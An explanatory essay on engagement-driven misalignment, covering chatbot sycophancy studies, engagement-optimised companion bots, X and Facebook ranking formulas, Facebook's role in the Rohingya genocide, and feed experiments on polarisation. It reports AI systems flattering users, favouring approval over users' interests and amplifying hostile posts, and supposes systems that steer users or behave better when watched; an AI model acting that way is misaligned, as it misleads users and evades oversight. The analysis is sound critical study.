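# Whether engagement-driven misalignment can scale to catastrophe

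## What engagement-driven misalignment is, and what would count as catastrophe

Engagement-driven misalignment is the tendency of an AI system to pursue engagement or user approval when these conflict with the interests of the user or society. Engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. This kind of misalignment can occur in recommender systems, which choose and order what people see on platforms such as TikTok, YouTube and X. It can also occur in chatbots such as ChatGPT when developers train or select them on feedback from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up ratings.

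The problem can arise without bad intent. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) describes a systematic mismatch between what the software does well, which is to predict behaviour, and what people want, need or value. Lerman connects this mismatch to political hostility, distress among adolescents and declining trust, but grants that researchers still dispute how far social media causes the distress. People also disagree about how bad the problem could get. Some expect limited harm that societies will notice and repair, while others think it could contribute to a permanent loss for civilisation as a whole.

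### The feedback loop

X's feed is a convenient example because the company has published the code. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the software uses a user's past engagement to predict, for each candidate post, the probability of 15 responses, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a block and a report. It combines these probabilities into a weighted score and ranks the posts by it. The platform records whether the user then scrolls, pauses, replies or leaves, and that record affects what the user sees next and becomes training data for later versions of the software. Lerman describes this cycle as behaviour, data, algorithm, exposure, and behaviour again. Users can object by blocking or reporting, but none of the 15 responses measures whether they were glad, a day later, to have spent the time.

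For a chatbot, the loop operates through training, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses using a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely, a method known as reinforcement learning. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others concern whether users like the answer. Before release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly assigned groups of users, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User approval can therefore affect both how developers train the model and whether they release it.

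A developer can also optimize a chatbot for engagement without retraining it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of this on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The team trained a second model to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. At each turn, the chatbot drafted several replies and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew by up to 70% and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. The team took longer conversations as a sign of enjoyment. Many users no doubt were enjoying themselves, but the team could not distinguish enjoyment from compulsion with this data.

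### Where approval and interest part company

The everyday case is a chatbot giving people advice about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In one exchange from their material, highlighted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and blamed the park. The top-voted human answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. A chatbot would probably get more thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o's answer.

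Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of this flattery. In two experiments, about 1,600 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where a crowd of outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong. Compared with participants who read a critical reply, those who read a flattering one rated themselves more "in the right", by roughly 62% in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and were less willing to make amends, by 28% and 21% respectively. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat. The effects were smaller, with flattered participants rating themselves 25% more in the right and being 10% less willing to make amends. Participants nonetheless rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

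The imagined disputes are stronger evidence that users were left worse off, because nobody had judged who was at fault in the real ones, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. All three experiments also measured people's intentions after a single exchange, not what they later did. Still, a developer who chose between the two versions based on users' approval or their intention to use it again would choose the one that left people less willing to reconcile after a dispute.

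Engagement is not bad in itself. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a student who benefits from longer conversations with a teaching chatbot. It contrasts this with a person who plays calm music while working. The platform gains from every additional track, but the listener gains only if the music stays calm.

### Why pressure can grow with the number of users

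A firm can only select for differences it can detect, and what it can detect depends on how many users it has. Suppose a firm wants to know whether version B of a product brings back more users than version A, and about half return in any case. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of users needed in each group:

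n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here p is the average return rate and δ is the true difference the firm hopes to find. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 reflect the usual conventions, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. With p at one half, 2p(1 − p) equals 0.5, and solving for δ gives:

δ ≈ 2.8 × √(0.5/n)

The smallest detectable difference is about 2 percentage points with 10,000 users per group and about 0.2 points with a million per group.

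A difference of 0.2 percentage points means two more people in every thousand come back. No user would notice it, and neither would an employee trying both versions. On a product with 100 million users, it means 200,000 more people come back.

Effects of this size are common in the industry. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, and that a change to its search engine Bing rarely moves a measure by more than 0.3%. At a return rate of 50%, that is 0.15 percentage points, and the formula calls for about 1.7 million users per group to detect it. Small gains can also add up, as when 250 experiments on Airbnb's search ranking over 18 months raised the share of visitors who booked by a cumulative 6%. But some effects are too small to detect even in large tests. When the SeaWorld Orlando website tested rounded buttons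 with more than 1.4 million users per group, the two versions differed by 0.08 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

The formula assumes one independent yes-or-no result per user. Firms that count repeated sessions by the same people need larger samples, and Zhou and colleagues describe a planned one-week test that turned out to need four. More importantly, the same arithmetic applies to whatever the firm counts as a success, so having more users helps it select more precisely for that outcome. With the same million users, a firm could detect an equally tiny effect on sleep or regret if it measured them.

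A larger user base also produces more training data. When Irvine and colleagues increased their scoring model's training data from 62,000 to 24 million examples, the gain in conversation length grew with the logarithm of the data and reached about 50%. A change in input format accounted for part of this growth, but the gain had not leveled off at the largest dataset.

### The measurement objection

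Engineers who build recommender systems reasonably complain that nobody has told them how to measure whether a feed is "aligned". People would surely rather have their current recommendations than a random selection, so by that standard the feed is already aligned. Getting a better measure from users is hard because few of them rate anything, and those who do may ask for documentaries and then watch crime shows. If a service gives people what they asked for and more of them cancel, it is unclear whether their requests or their behavior showed what they really wanted. A subscription business can also argue that its interests should follow its users' because it earns money from continued subscriptions rather than viewing time.

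Beating a random list is a very weak test. Some people switch recommendations off because they lose more time to them than they want to, and a slightly stricter test would be whether users are better off with the recommender than without it. Lerman proposes separating three quantities that engagement data do not distinguish: behaviour, which is what people do; preference, which may differ between an impulse and a considered judgment; and value, which can change under long exposure. Measuring them takes surveys, direct questions about wellbeing, and studies that follow the same people over time. This is still a research programme, and the engineers are right that no agreed number exists.

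*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave Bing users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked good by comparison. Bing's analysts saw that these measures could rise when search got worse, and the company made how often users return a central measure instead, reasoning that satisfied users come back. This works when badly served users leave. In the flattery experiments, however, participants were more inclined to return to the model that served them badly, so Bing's new measure would have favored the worse chatbot.

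If the objection is right and nobody can measure misalignment, then nobody can claim with much confidence that it is small or that the public would notice if it grew.

### Four scales of outcome

Arguments about engagement often slide from one size of harm to another, so it helps to keep four apart.

Harm to individuals falls on particular users, such as Molly Russell, who died aged 14. A British inquest found that her death was an act of self-harm, and that material she had seen online was harming her at the time. Platforms had served her more than 2,100 items on depression, self-harm and suicide in her last six months. Mass social harm affects whole societies, through entrenched hostility between groups, a collapse of trust in elections, or even mass killing. Humanity can still recover from even the worst of these and change course.

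An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including permanent loss of control over its future. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely but is not itself a catastrophe. A public that cannot agree on basic facts during a pandemic or a nuclear crisis would be a risk factor.

A harm does not become an existential catastrophe just by reaching more users. Suppose a feed leaves one user in a thousand seriously worse off. With ten million users that is 10,000 people, and with a billion it is a million. Harm of this kind grows in proportion to the number of users, so the world's population limits it. To become an existential catastrophe, it would have to get far worse per person or cross a threshold beyond which the effect jumps. Banks have such a threshold, since a bank can pay a few anxious depositors every day but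 fails when enough of them arrive at once. A democracy might be similar. It can survive some voters rejecting every result they dislike, but above some unknown share it may no longer manage a peaceful transfer of power.

Lerman argues that feedback loops turn small early differences into large and irreversible ones, and cites the MusicLab experiment, in which visitors chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to get early downloads became more visible, which led to more downloads. As a result, a song's popularity varied widely between identical copies of the site, and its quality predicted its success poorly. This is good evidence that outcomes can be out of proportion to their causes, but weak evidence that they are irreversible, since whoever runs a music chart can reset it.

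### The two arguments

The case that the harm is bounded and correctable rests on four premises.

1. The systems are narrow. A feed orders posts and a chatbot writes text, and neither commands an army or runs a power grid. It would count against this premise if firms gave engagement-trained assistants control over money, accounts or public decisions.
2. The systems are not agentic: they do not plan over many steps towards a goal, so nothing in them resists when engineers change them. Contrary evidence would be a system, trained only on engagement, that steers people over many exchanges into becoming easier to engage, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed of feeds that maximise click-through, or one that behaves better when testers are watching.
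3. The damage is visible. OpenAI completed the release of a sycophantic model on a Friday in April 2025 and began to withdraw it the following Monday. Long delays before discovery would tell the other way. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that averages over all users can hide severe harm to a few, and that the platforms hold the data that would reveal it. Missing data do not prove harm, but they do weaken any assurance that outsiders would see it.
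4. People who see the damage can correct it in time. The premise fails if firms or governments know of a serious harm for years and leave it in place because the remedy costs engagement. Lerman adds that disclosure alone repairs nothing, since users who understand exactly how a feed works on them remain exposed to it.

Whether engagement-driven misalignment could become catastrophic depends mostly on how well people can see and correct the harm. A feed can set people against each other without having a plan, so a system's narrowness and lack of goals limit the kinds of damage it can do more than the amount.

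The opposing case starts from a premise about incentives and reaches its conclusion by two routes, accumulated damage (premises 2 and 3) and persuasive assistants (premise 4).

1. Selection for engagement continues even where it hurts users, because a firm that stops will lose them to one that does not. Lerman cites field experiments in which altered feeds modestly reduced polarisation without a large loss of engagement, and that already counts somewhat against this premise. Firms that adopted such feeds and kept their customers would count more.
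2. Damage to shared knowledge accumulates faster than societies repair it. Effects that fade soon after exposure ends would undercut this.
3. The accumulated damage weakens the press, courts, elections and science, through which societies find and fix their mistakes. This is where the argument meets the wider hypotheses of accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment. Heavily exposed societies that went on correcting their errors as quickly as before would be evidence against it.
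4. Capable assistants remove the old bounds without any slow build-up. A feed can only choose among posts that exist, whereas an assistant can compose an argument for one person, in private, and draw on what that person told it last month. The evidence to look for on the other side is experiments in which stronger or more personalised models change minds no more than older ones did.
5. A society that loses the ability to correct itself may never regain it. Recoveries from long periods of censorship and propaganda speak against this, provided that the same means of recovery would still be available.

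Only the claim of existential catastrophe needs the fifth premise. Engagement-driven misalignment would still be an existential risk factor if it made a society's judgment worse than usual in the years when some other danger arrives.

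## Facebook in Myanmar: engagement ranking and mass violence

In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 others into Bangladesh. It had used Facebook for years to spread hostility towards them. Facebook's feed had no aims and could only rank posts, so the case is a test of how much those limits protect people when a system's users have harmful aims.

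In Myanmar, Facebook hosted what people posted, and its ranking software chose which posts each user saw. Evidence about the hosting is plentiful, but there is much less about the ranking, which is the only part that involves engagement-driven misalignment.

### The violence and the army's use of Facebook

Before the violence, about 815,000 Rohingya lived in Myanmar's northern Rakhine State. Laws and official practice had long restricted their citizenship, movement, marriages and births, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). A Rohingya armed group attacked the security forces in October 2016 and again on 25 August 2017, when it struck at least 30 outposts. The army responded with what it called clearance operations. Soldiers massacred and raped civilians and burned all or part of 392 villages. The International Court of Justice, the highest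 court of the United Nations, estimated that about 10,000 Rohingya died, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. This was the first time it had found a state responsible for committing genocide, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The dissenting judges disputed the army's purpose more than its actions, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) explains. They held that even if the evidence were fully proven, an intent to destroy the Rohingya would not be the only reasonable inference.

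Facebook spread quickly in Myanmar after the government opened the telephone market in 2013 and 2014. Before then, a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. By 2018 Facebook had more than 18 million users in the country and was the main or only source of news for many of them, according to BBC News' *Facebook admits it was used to 'incite offline violence' in Myanmar* (2018). Those users made up about a third of the population, though Quartz reported a local marketing agency's estimate that was nearer a fifth. By either estimate most people had no account, but a rumour that starts on Facebook can spread far by word of mouth.

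The court found that the military had organised a coordinated Facebook network that portrayed the Rohingya as a threat, and counted this as part of the evidence of intent. Paul Mozur's *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar's Military* (The New York Times, 2018) describes the operation, which involved as many as 700 people. They set up pages about pop stars and national heroes, gathered followers, and then used the pages to spread hatred. In September 2017 military intelligence also sent warnings through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service, telling Buddhists that jihadist attacks were coming and telling Muslims that Buddhist monks were organising against them. Feed ranking doesn't deliver private messages, so that part of the campaign would have worked just as well without ranking.

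Facebook had few reviewers who could read Burmese. In *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported that only two of the people reviewing posts for the company in early 2015 spoke the language. By June 2018, an outside contractor had about 60 people doing this work, or one for every 300,000 users. Activists and researchers had been warning of the danger since 2013. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

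### What the inquiries concluded

The best-known statement about Facebook's role dates from March 2018, when Marzuki Darusman, chair of a United Nations fact-finding mission, spoke of the "determining role" of social media in the conflict, as Time reported. The mission was more careful in its full findings that August and September. It called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. But it left causation open and asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts and messages had led to discrimination and violence. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) took up that request.

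Asia Times counted 289 mentions of Facebook in the mission's 444-page report. Most cite it as the source of speeches, photographs and statements that officers and officials had posted. These mentions show that Facebook carried the army's message and that investigators could later use the posts against the people who wrote them, but not how many people saw a post because Facebook's software had moved it up their feed.

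Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that specialises in human rights and business. Facebook funded the work, which ran from May to September 2018, but BSR kept editorial control, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR concluded that the platform had become an "enabling environment" for human rights abuse. In *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), it described a minority of users trying to incite violence in a country where the rule of law was weak and most people were still learning to judge what they read online. These conclusions are again about what Facebook hosted and how badly it policed that content. News outlets treated the assessment as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls it anodyne.

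Amnesty International went much further on ranking. It concluded that the algorithms of Meta, Facebook's parent company, "proactively amplified and promoted" content inciting violence against the Rohingya, and that this substantially increased the risk of mass violence. It also said Meta knew or should have known what its systems were doing. Some of the evidence came from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. In one of these, from 2020, staff traced more than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims, to Facebook's own suggestions of what to watch next.

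That is evidence of amplification, but it concerns one video, and the document dates from three years after the massacres. Amnesty was also assessing responsibility. Under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, a company can contribute to a harm that others commit, and owe the victims a remedy, even if no one has worked out how much smaller the harm would have been without its contribution. Amnesty made a good case that Meta contributed in this sense, but it did not estimate how many fewer people would have died or fled if Facebook had shown posts in chronological order.

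### How the 2018 formula scored posts

Facebook had ordered its feed partly by engagement since 2009, but outsiders know little about the weights it used in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The best-documented weights came in January 2018, when the company began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz published the point values in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021). A like earned one point, while an emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, or a reshare without added text earned five. A substantial comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected.

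As on X, the software applied these weights to the responses it predicted. Without the multipliers, the calculation is roughly:

score = 1 × likes + 5 × (reactions + plain reshares) + 30 × (substantial comments and reshares)

Suppose the software must show either a wedding photo or a false rumour that men from a minority have attacked a local woman. The numbers below are invented, and show the responses it predicts from every thousand people who see each post.

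| Expected response | Points each | Wedding photo | Rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Heart reactions | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Angry reactions | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Plain reshares | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Substantial comments | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| **Score** | | **215** | **510** |

The photo gets more responses than the rumour, 113 against 78, and five times as many likes. The rumour still scores more than twice as high because the formula gives more weight to the kinds of responses it gets. Nearly half of the rumour's score comes from eight comments. The formula counts a comment that refutes the rumour the same as one that spreads it, so users who argue with a false post help to show it to more people.

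Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage because it did well under the new formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from about half to 80%. The researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2020 staff proposed that the software stop favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for civic and health content, but Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was reluctant to extend the change if it would reduce the interactions that the formula counted.

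The angry reaction has a similar history. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, The Washington Post, 2021) reported that Facebook's data scientists had confirmed by 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Facebook lowered the reaction's weight in its ranking in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the platform did not fall. The company had feared a loss that did not come, and the harmful setting had lasted for years. This differs from the case for catastrophe, which assumes that firms keep harmful settings because they would lose users without them.

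The rumour would still have outranked the wedding photo without the points for angry reactions, mostly because of its comments. With every other weight at its 2018 value, the rumour's score would have fallen from 510 to 310.

None of this can have caused the violence of 2017, because Facebook adopted the formula afterwards. Merrill and Oremus found that one part of it, counting an emoji reaction as five likes, began in 2017 and so may have been in use during the massacres, but nobody has published evidence of its effect in Myanmar. The formula is still relevant because it shows how a ranking system can favour hostile posts without anyone intending it, and how a company behaves once its own staff have pointed this out.

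### Meta's response and the lawsuits

According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), Meta for years described Facebook in Myanmar as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that the company failed to moderate well enough. The company admitted the moderation failure in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), which accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

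Facebook made substantial changes in 2018. In August it banned the army's commander-in-chief and removed 52 pages and 18 accounts with almost 12 million followers between them. By the end of the year it had about 100 Burmese speakers reviewing posts. It also kept data from the pages it took down and, according to a later update (Facebook, 2018), began giving it to the United Nations investigators collecting evidence of crimes in Myanmar. The International Court of Justice gave considerable weight to material from those investigators. All these measures dealt with what Facebook hosted, and the company introduced the new ranking formula in the same year.

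They may not last. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes a surge of hate speech against Rohingya refugees elsewhere in Southeast Asia, at a time when social media companies have stepped back from moderation.

Rohingya plaintiffs sued Facebook in California in 2021. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, they allege that Facebook arranged with telephone companies to pre-load its app on mobile phones, and that it adjusted its algorithms to boost negative content to increase engagement and advertising revenue. A district judge dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year time limit. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act instead, which protects web companies from liability for publishing what their users post, according to MediaPost's *Court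 Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. The plaintiffs had tried unsuccessfully to have foreign law applied in place of Section 230. The majority did not decide whether the Constitution allows a state to replace a federal statute with foreign law, so future plaintiffs may try again, according to internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*.

The judges were uneasy about the result. Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objects that they brought up Section 230 themselves and then criticised its effect. Curley (2026), in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, reports that by June two of the plaintiffs had asked the full court to rehear the case and Meta was opposing them. Lawyers in Britain sent Facebook a parallel claim in 2021, and TRT World's *Myanmar's Rohingya sue Facebook for enabling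 'genocide'* put the value of the two actions at nearly $200 billion. Other plaintiffs have won verdicts against Meta in the United States, but the courts there rejected the Rohingya claim without examining whether ranking contributed to the genocide.

### How much the ranking mattered

Myanmar's history gives strong reason to doubt that Facebook's engagement ranking mattered much. Around 200,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed. Violence in Rakhine displaced some 140,000 people in 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online. The army had its own chain of command and broadcasters, and it did not need a recommender system to choose whom to attack.

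Anyone who gives the ranking more weight has to explain how a feed could affect soldiers acting on orders. It could have had more effect on civilians. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the court found Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by individuals acting alongside its forces. Years of posts portraying Muslims as invaders may have made some of those people readier to join in, and made many others less inclined to object. But the judges rejected a separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide. That claim concerned the state's conduct and required a high standard of proof, so its rejection does not mean the posts had no effect, but it leaves the link between online speech and civilian violence without a judicial finding to support it.

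Researchers could get better evidence by comparing what people in Rakhine saw in 2016 and 2017 with what an unranked feed would have shown them, then checking whether civilians joined the attacks more often where the difference was larger. Only Meta could supply the data on what people saw. Experiments on feeds and polarisation in other countries are a poor substitute because none took place in a country preparing for mass killing. From what is known, ranking probably brought the army's message to more people and made some of the violence more likely, but the army would probably have attacked without it.

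The system's narrowness limited what it could do, since Facebook would not have produced a genocide without the army. But its lack of goals did very little to protect the Rohingya, because the army already had a goal and could use the feed to pursue it.

Myanmar is evidence against the claim that people will correct visible damage in time. The hate speech was public, although the army's authorship was hidden, and outsiders began reporting it to Facebook in 2013. The company did not act decisively until August 2018, a year after most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine had fled. Commercial pressure only partly explains the five-year delay, and neglect was enough to hold up an inexpensive remedy. The plaintiffs' own complaint describes Myanmar as a market from which Facebook had very little to gain, and a few dozen more Burmese-speaking reviewers would have cost a company of its size almost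 nothing.

The harm also stayed within one region. It was terrible, but it did not threaten humanity's ability to recover. Much of the pressure that eventually changed Facebook's conduct came from United Nations investigators, foreign reporters and human rights groups, most of whom did not get their news from a Burmese-language feed. If ranking damaged public judgment in many large countries at once, there would be fewer such outsiders to notice.

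## Experiments on what engagement-ranked feeds do to opinion

Since 2020, researchers have tested whether engagement ranking affects people's politics by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and comparing their opinions with those of users whose feeds stayed the same. Most of these experiments ran in the United States, on Facebook, Instagram and X. They are the most direct evidence on whether feeds damage a society's knowledge and politics, although each changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users, for three months at most.

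These experiments usually measure affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Survey respondents rate each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary, so that they can compare surveys. According to figures that Cunningham (2023) collected in a blog post on the Facebook experiments, the gap between the two ratings in the United States widened from about 25 degrees in 1978 to 50 in 2020. This was a rise of about 1.1 SD, so one SD is roughly 23 degrees.

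### The 2020 election studies

Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a feed that put the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. Its samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 SD, which is less than one degree.

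People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. According to Iyer's (2023) summary, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the uncivil posts they saw on Facebook fell by almost half, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or turnout. Two companion experiments on Facebook, one removing reshared posts and the other cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third, did not change polarisation either.

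A chronological feed has its own problems, so the null result could reflect a benefit and a harm that cancelled out. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, avoided this problem by taking people off the platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform, and paid a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay away for the first week only, so the comparison covers five weeks. Some people logged back in, but the larger payment cut daily use by about 83%.

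Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.030 SD, but neither result was significant after the team corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Taken at face value, the Facebook estimate would reverse about a year and a half of the long-run American rise in polarisation, which has averaged 0.021 SD a year. The team could rule out average effects larger than 0.04 SD on disagreement over issues and on belief that the election was legitimate. But among heavier users, access to Facebook reduced belief in the election's legitimacy. The experiment ended with the election, so it could not measure Facebook's effect in the weeks that followed, when the "Stop the Steal" movement was disputing the result.

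The results on knowledge are mixed. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower at telling real recent events from invented ones. They scored 0.042 SD higher at telling true claims from misinformation, but this difference was not significant after correction. College graduates outscored other people by more than 0.5 SD on both tests. Facebook seems to have spread both news and false rumours, and it is not obvious that its users would have been better informed without it.

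Deactivating an account removes the friends, groups and advertisements along with the ranking. If losing the whole platform changes polarisation by only about 0.03 SD in five weeks, the ranking probably has a small effect over that period too, unless the rest of the platform has the opposite effect.

People often cite an earlier experiment, from 2018, for the opposite conclusion. In it, a month off Facebook reduced an index of political polarisation by 0.16 SD. Cunningham points out that the largest change was in how often people remembered seeing news that helped them understand their own party's view rather than the other party's. That question is closer to measuring what people had read than how they felt. Without it, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. Neither of the study's two measures of affective polarisation changed significantly.

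### Facebook's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook had changed its ranking partway through the chronological-feed experiment. After the election, the company introduced temporary emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not accounted for them. The control group therefore spent part of the experiment using a ranking that limited misinformation more than usual. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics, told University College Dublin that the original paper made Facebook's standard algorithm look good at stopping misinformation, which he considered questionable.

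*Science* published the objection with a reply from the original team, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

The objection most weakens the finding that ranking protected people from untrustworthy sources, since the emergency measures targeted that kind of content. It weakens the polarisation result less, because Guess and colleagues began surveying people in early October, two weeks into the experiment, and collected some answers before the measures took effect. The objection barely applies to the deactivation experiment because it ended with the election. But Cunningham notes that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before these experiments began, so even October may not have been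 typical.

Bagchi and colleagues also identify a general weakness of such experiments. Academics publish their plans beforehand, while platforms can change their ranking without telling anyone, so a company could improve its feed while researchers are watching. Nobody has shown that Meta did this in 2020, when it had an obvious reason to act against false claims of fraud, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

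The collaboration is still producing papers. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a recent one with 30 authors, 12 of them current or former Meta employees. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but all the measurements relied on Meta's systems. The finding may also be out of date, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the paper acknowledges that exposure to falsehoods could increase.

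### Studies of X without the company's help

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied Twitter (now X) without needing its permission by asking users to install a browser extension (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about every post. The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 SD). The political posts among them also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17 SD).

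Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see posts from the ranked feed and from a chronological one. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political posts they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. This is good evidence of engagement-driven misalignment, since the software promoted political posts that people would engage with but said they would rather not see.

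When the team sorted the same posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking posts by what people say they want would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The 0.17 SD that Milli and colleagues found is not comparable with the 0.03 SD from the Facebook studies. Milli and colleagues measured how people felt immediately after reading a single post, whereas the Facebook surveys measured general attitudes weeks after people's feeds changed. A post can briefly annoy someone without changing those attitudes.

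Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested whether hostile posts affect people for longer than a minute. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed an extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and inserted more of them for others over seven days. The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer such posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did. People who had seen more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Northeastern University's account of the version *Science* published in 2025 also gives a change of about two degrees in each direction.

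Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each effect equals about three years of the long-run trend, but the margins of error are wide. The true warming could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the following day. The posts also affected people's anger and sadness while they were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

The two-degree effect in the X experiment is roughly three times the smallest effect that the Facebook experiment could detect. The difference between the two treatments may explain why the results differ. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feed on X, which cut people's exposure to them by about 90%. They recruited only people who saw a certain amount of politics, and hostile posts had made up a tenth of these participants' feeds. Guess and colleagues halved the uvcivil posts on Facebook, but these were only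 about 3% of what people saw. The X experiment also has wide margins of error, so the two results may not conflict.

Piccardi and colleagues sorted posts by their content, so their experiment tests the effect of hostile posts rather than of engagement ranking. The evidence linking hostility to engagement ranking comes mainly from Milli and colleagues, who found that the ranking promotes hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found weaker support for this link, since political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

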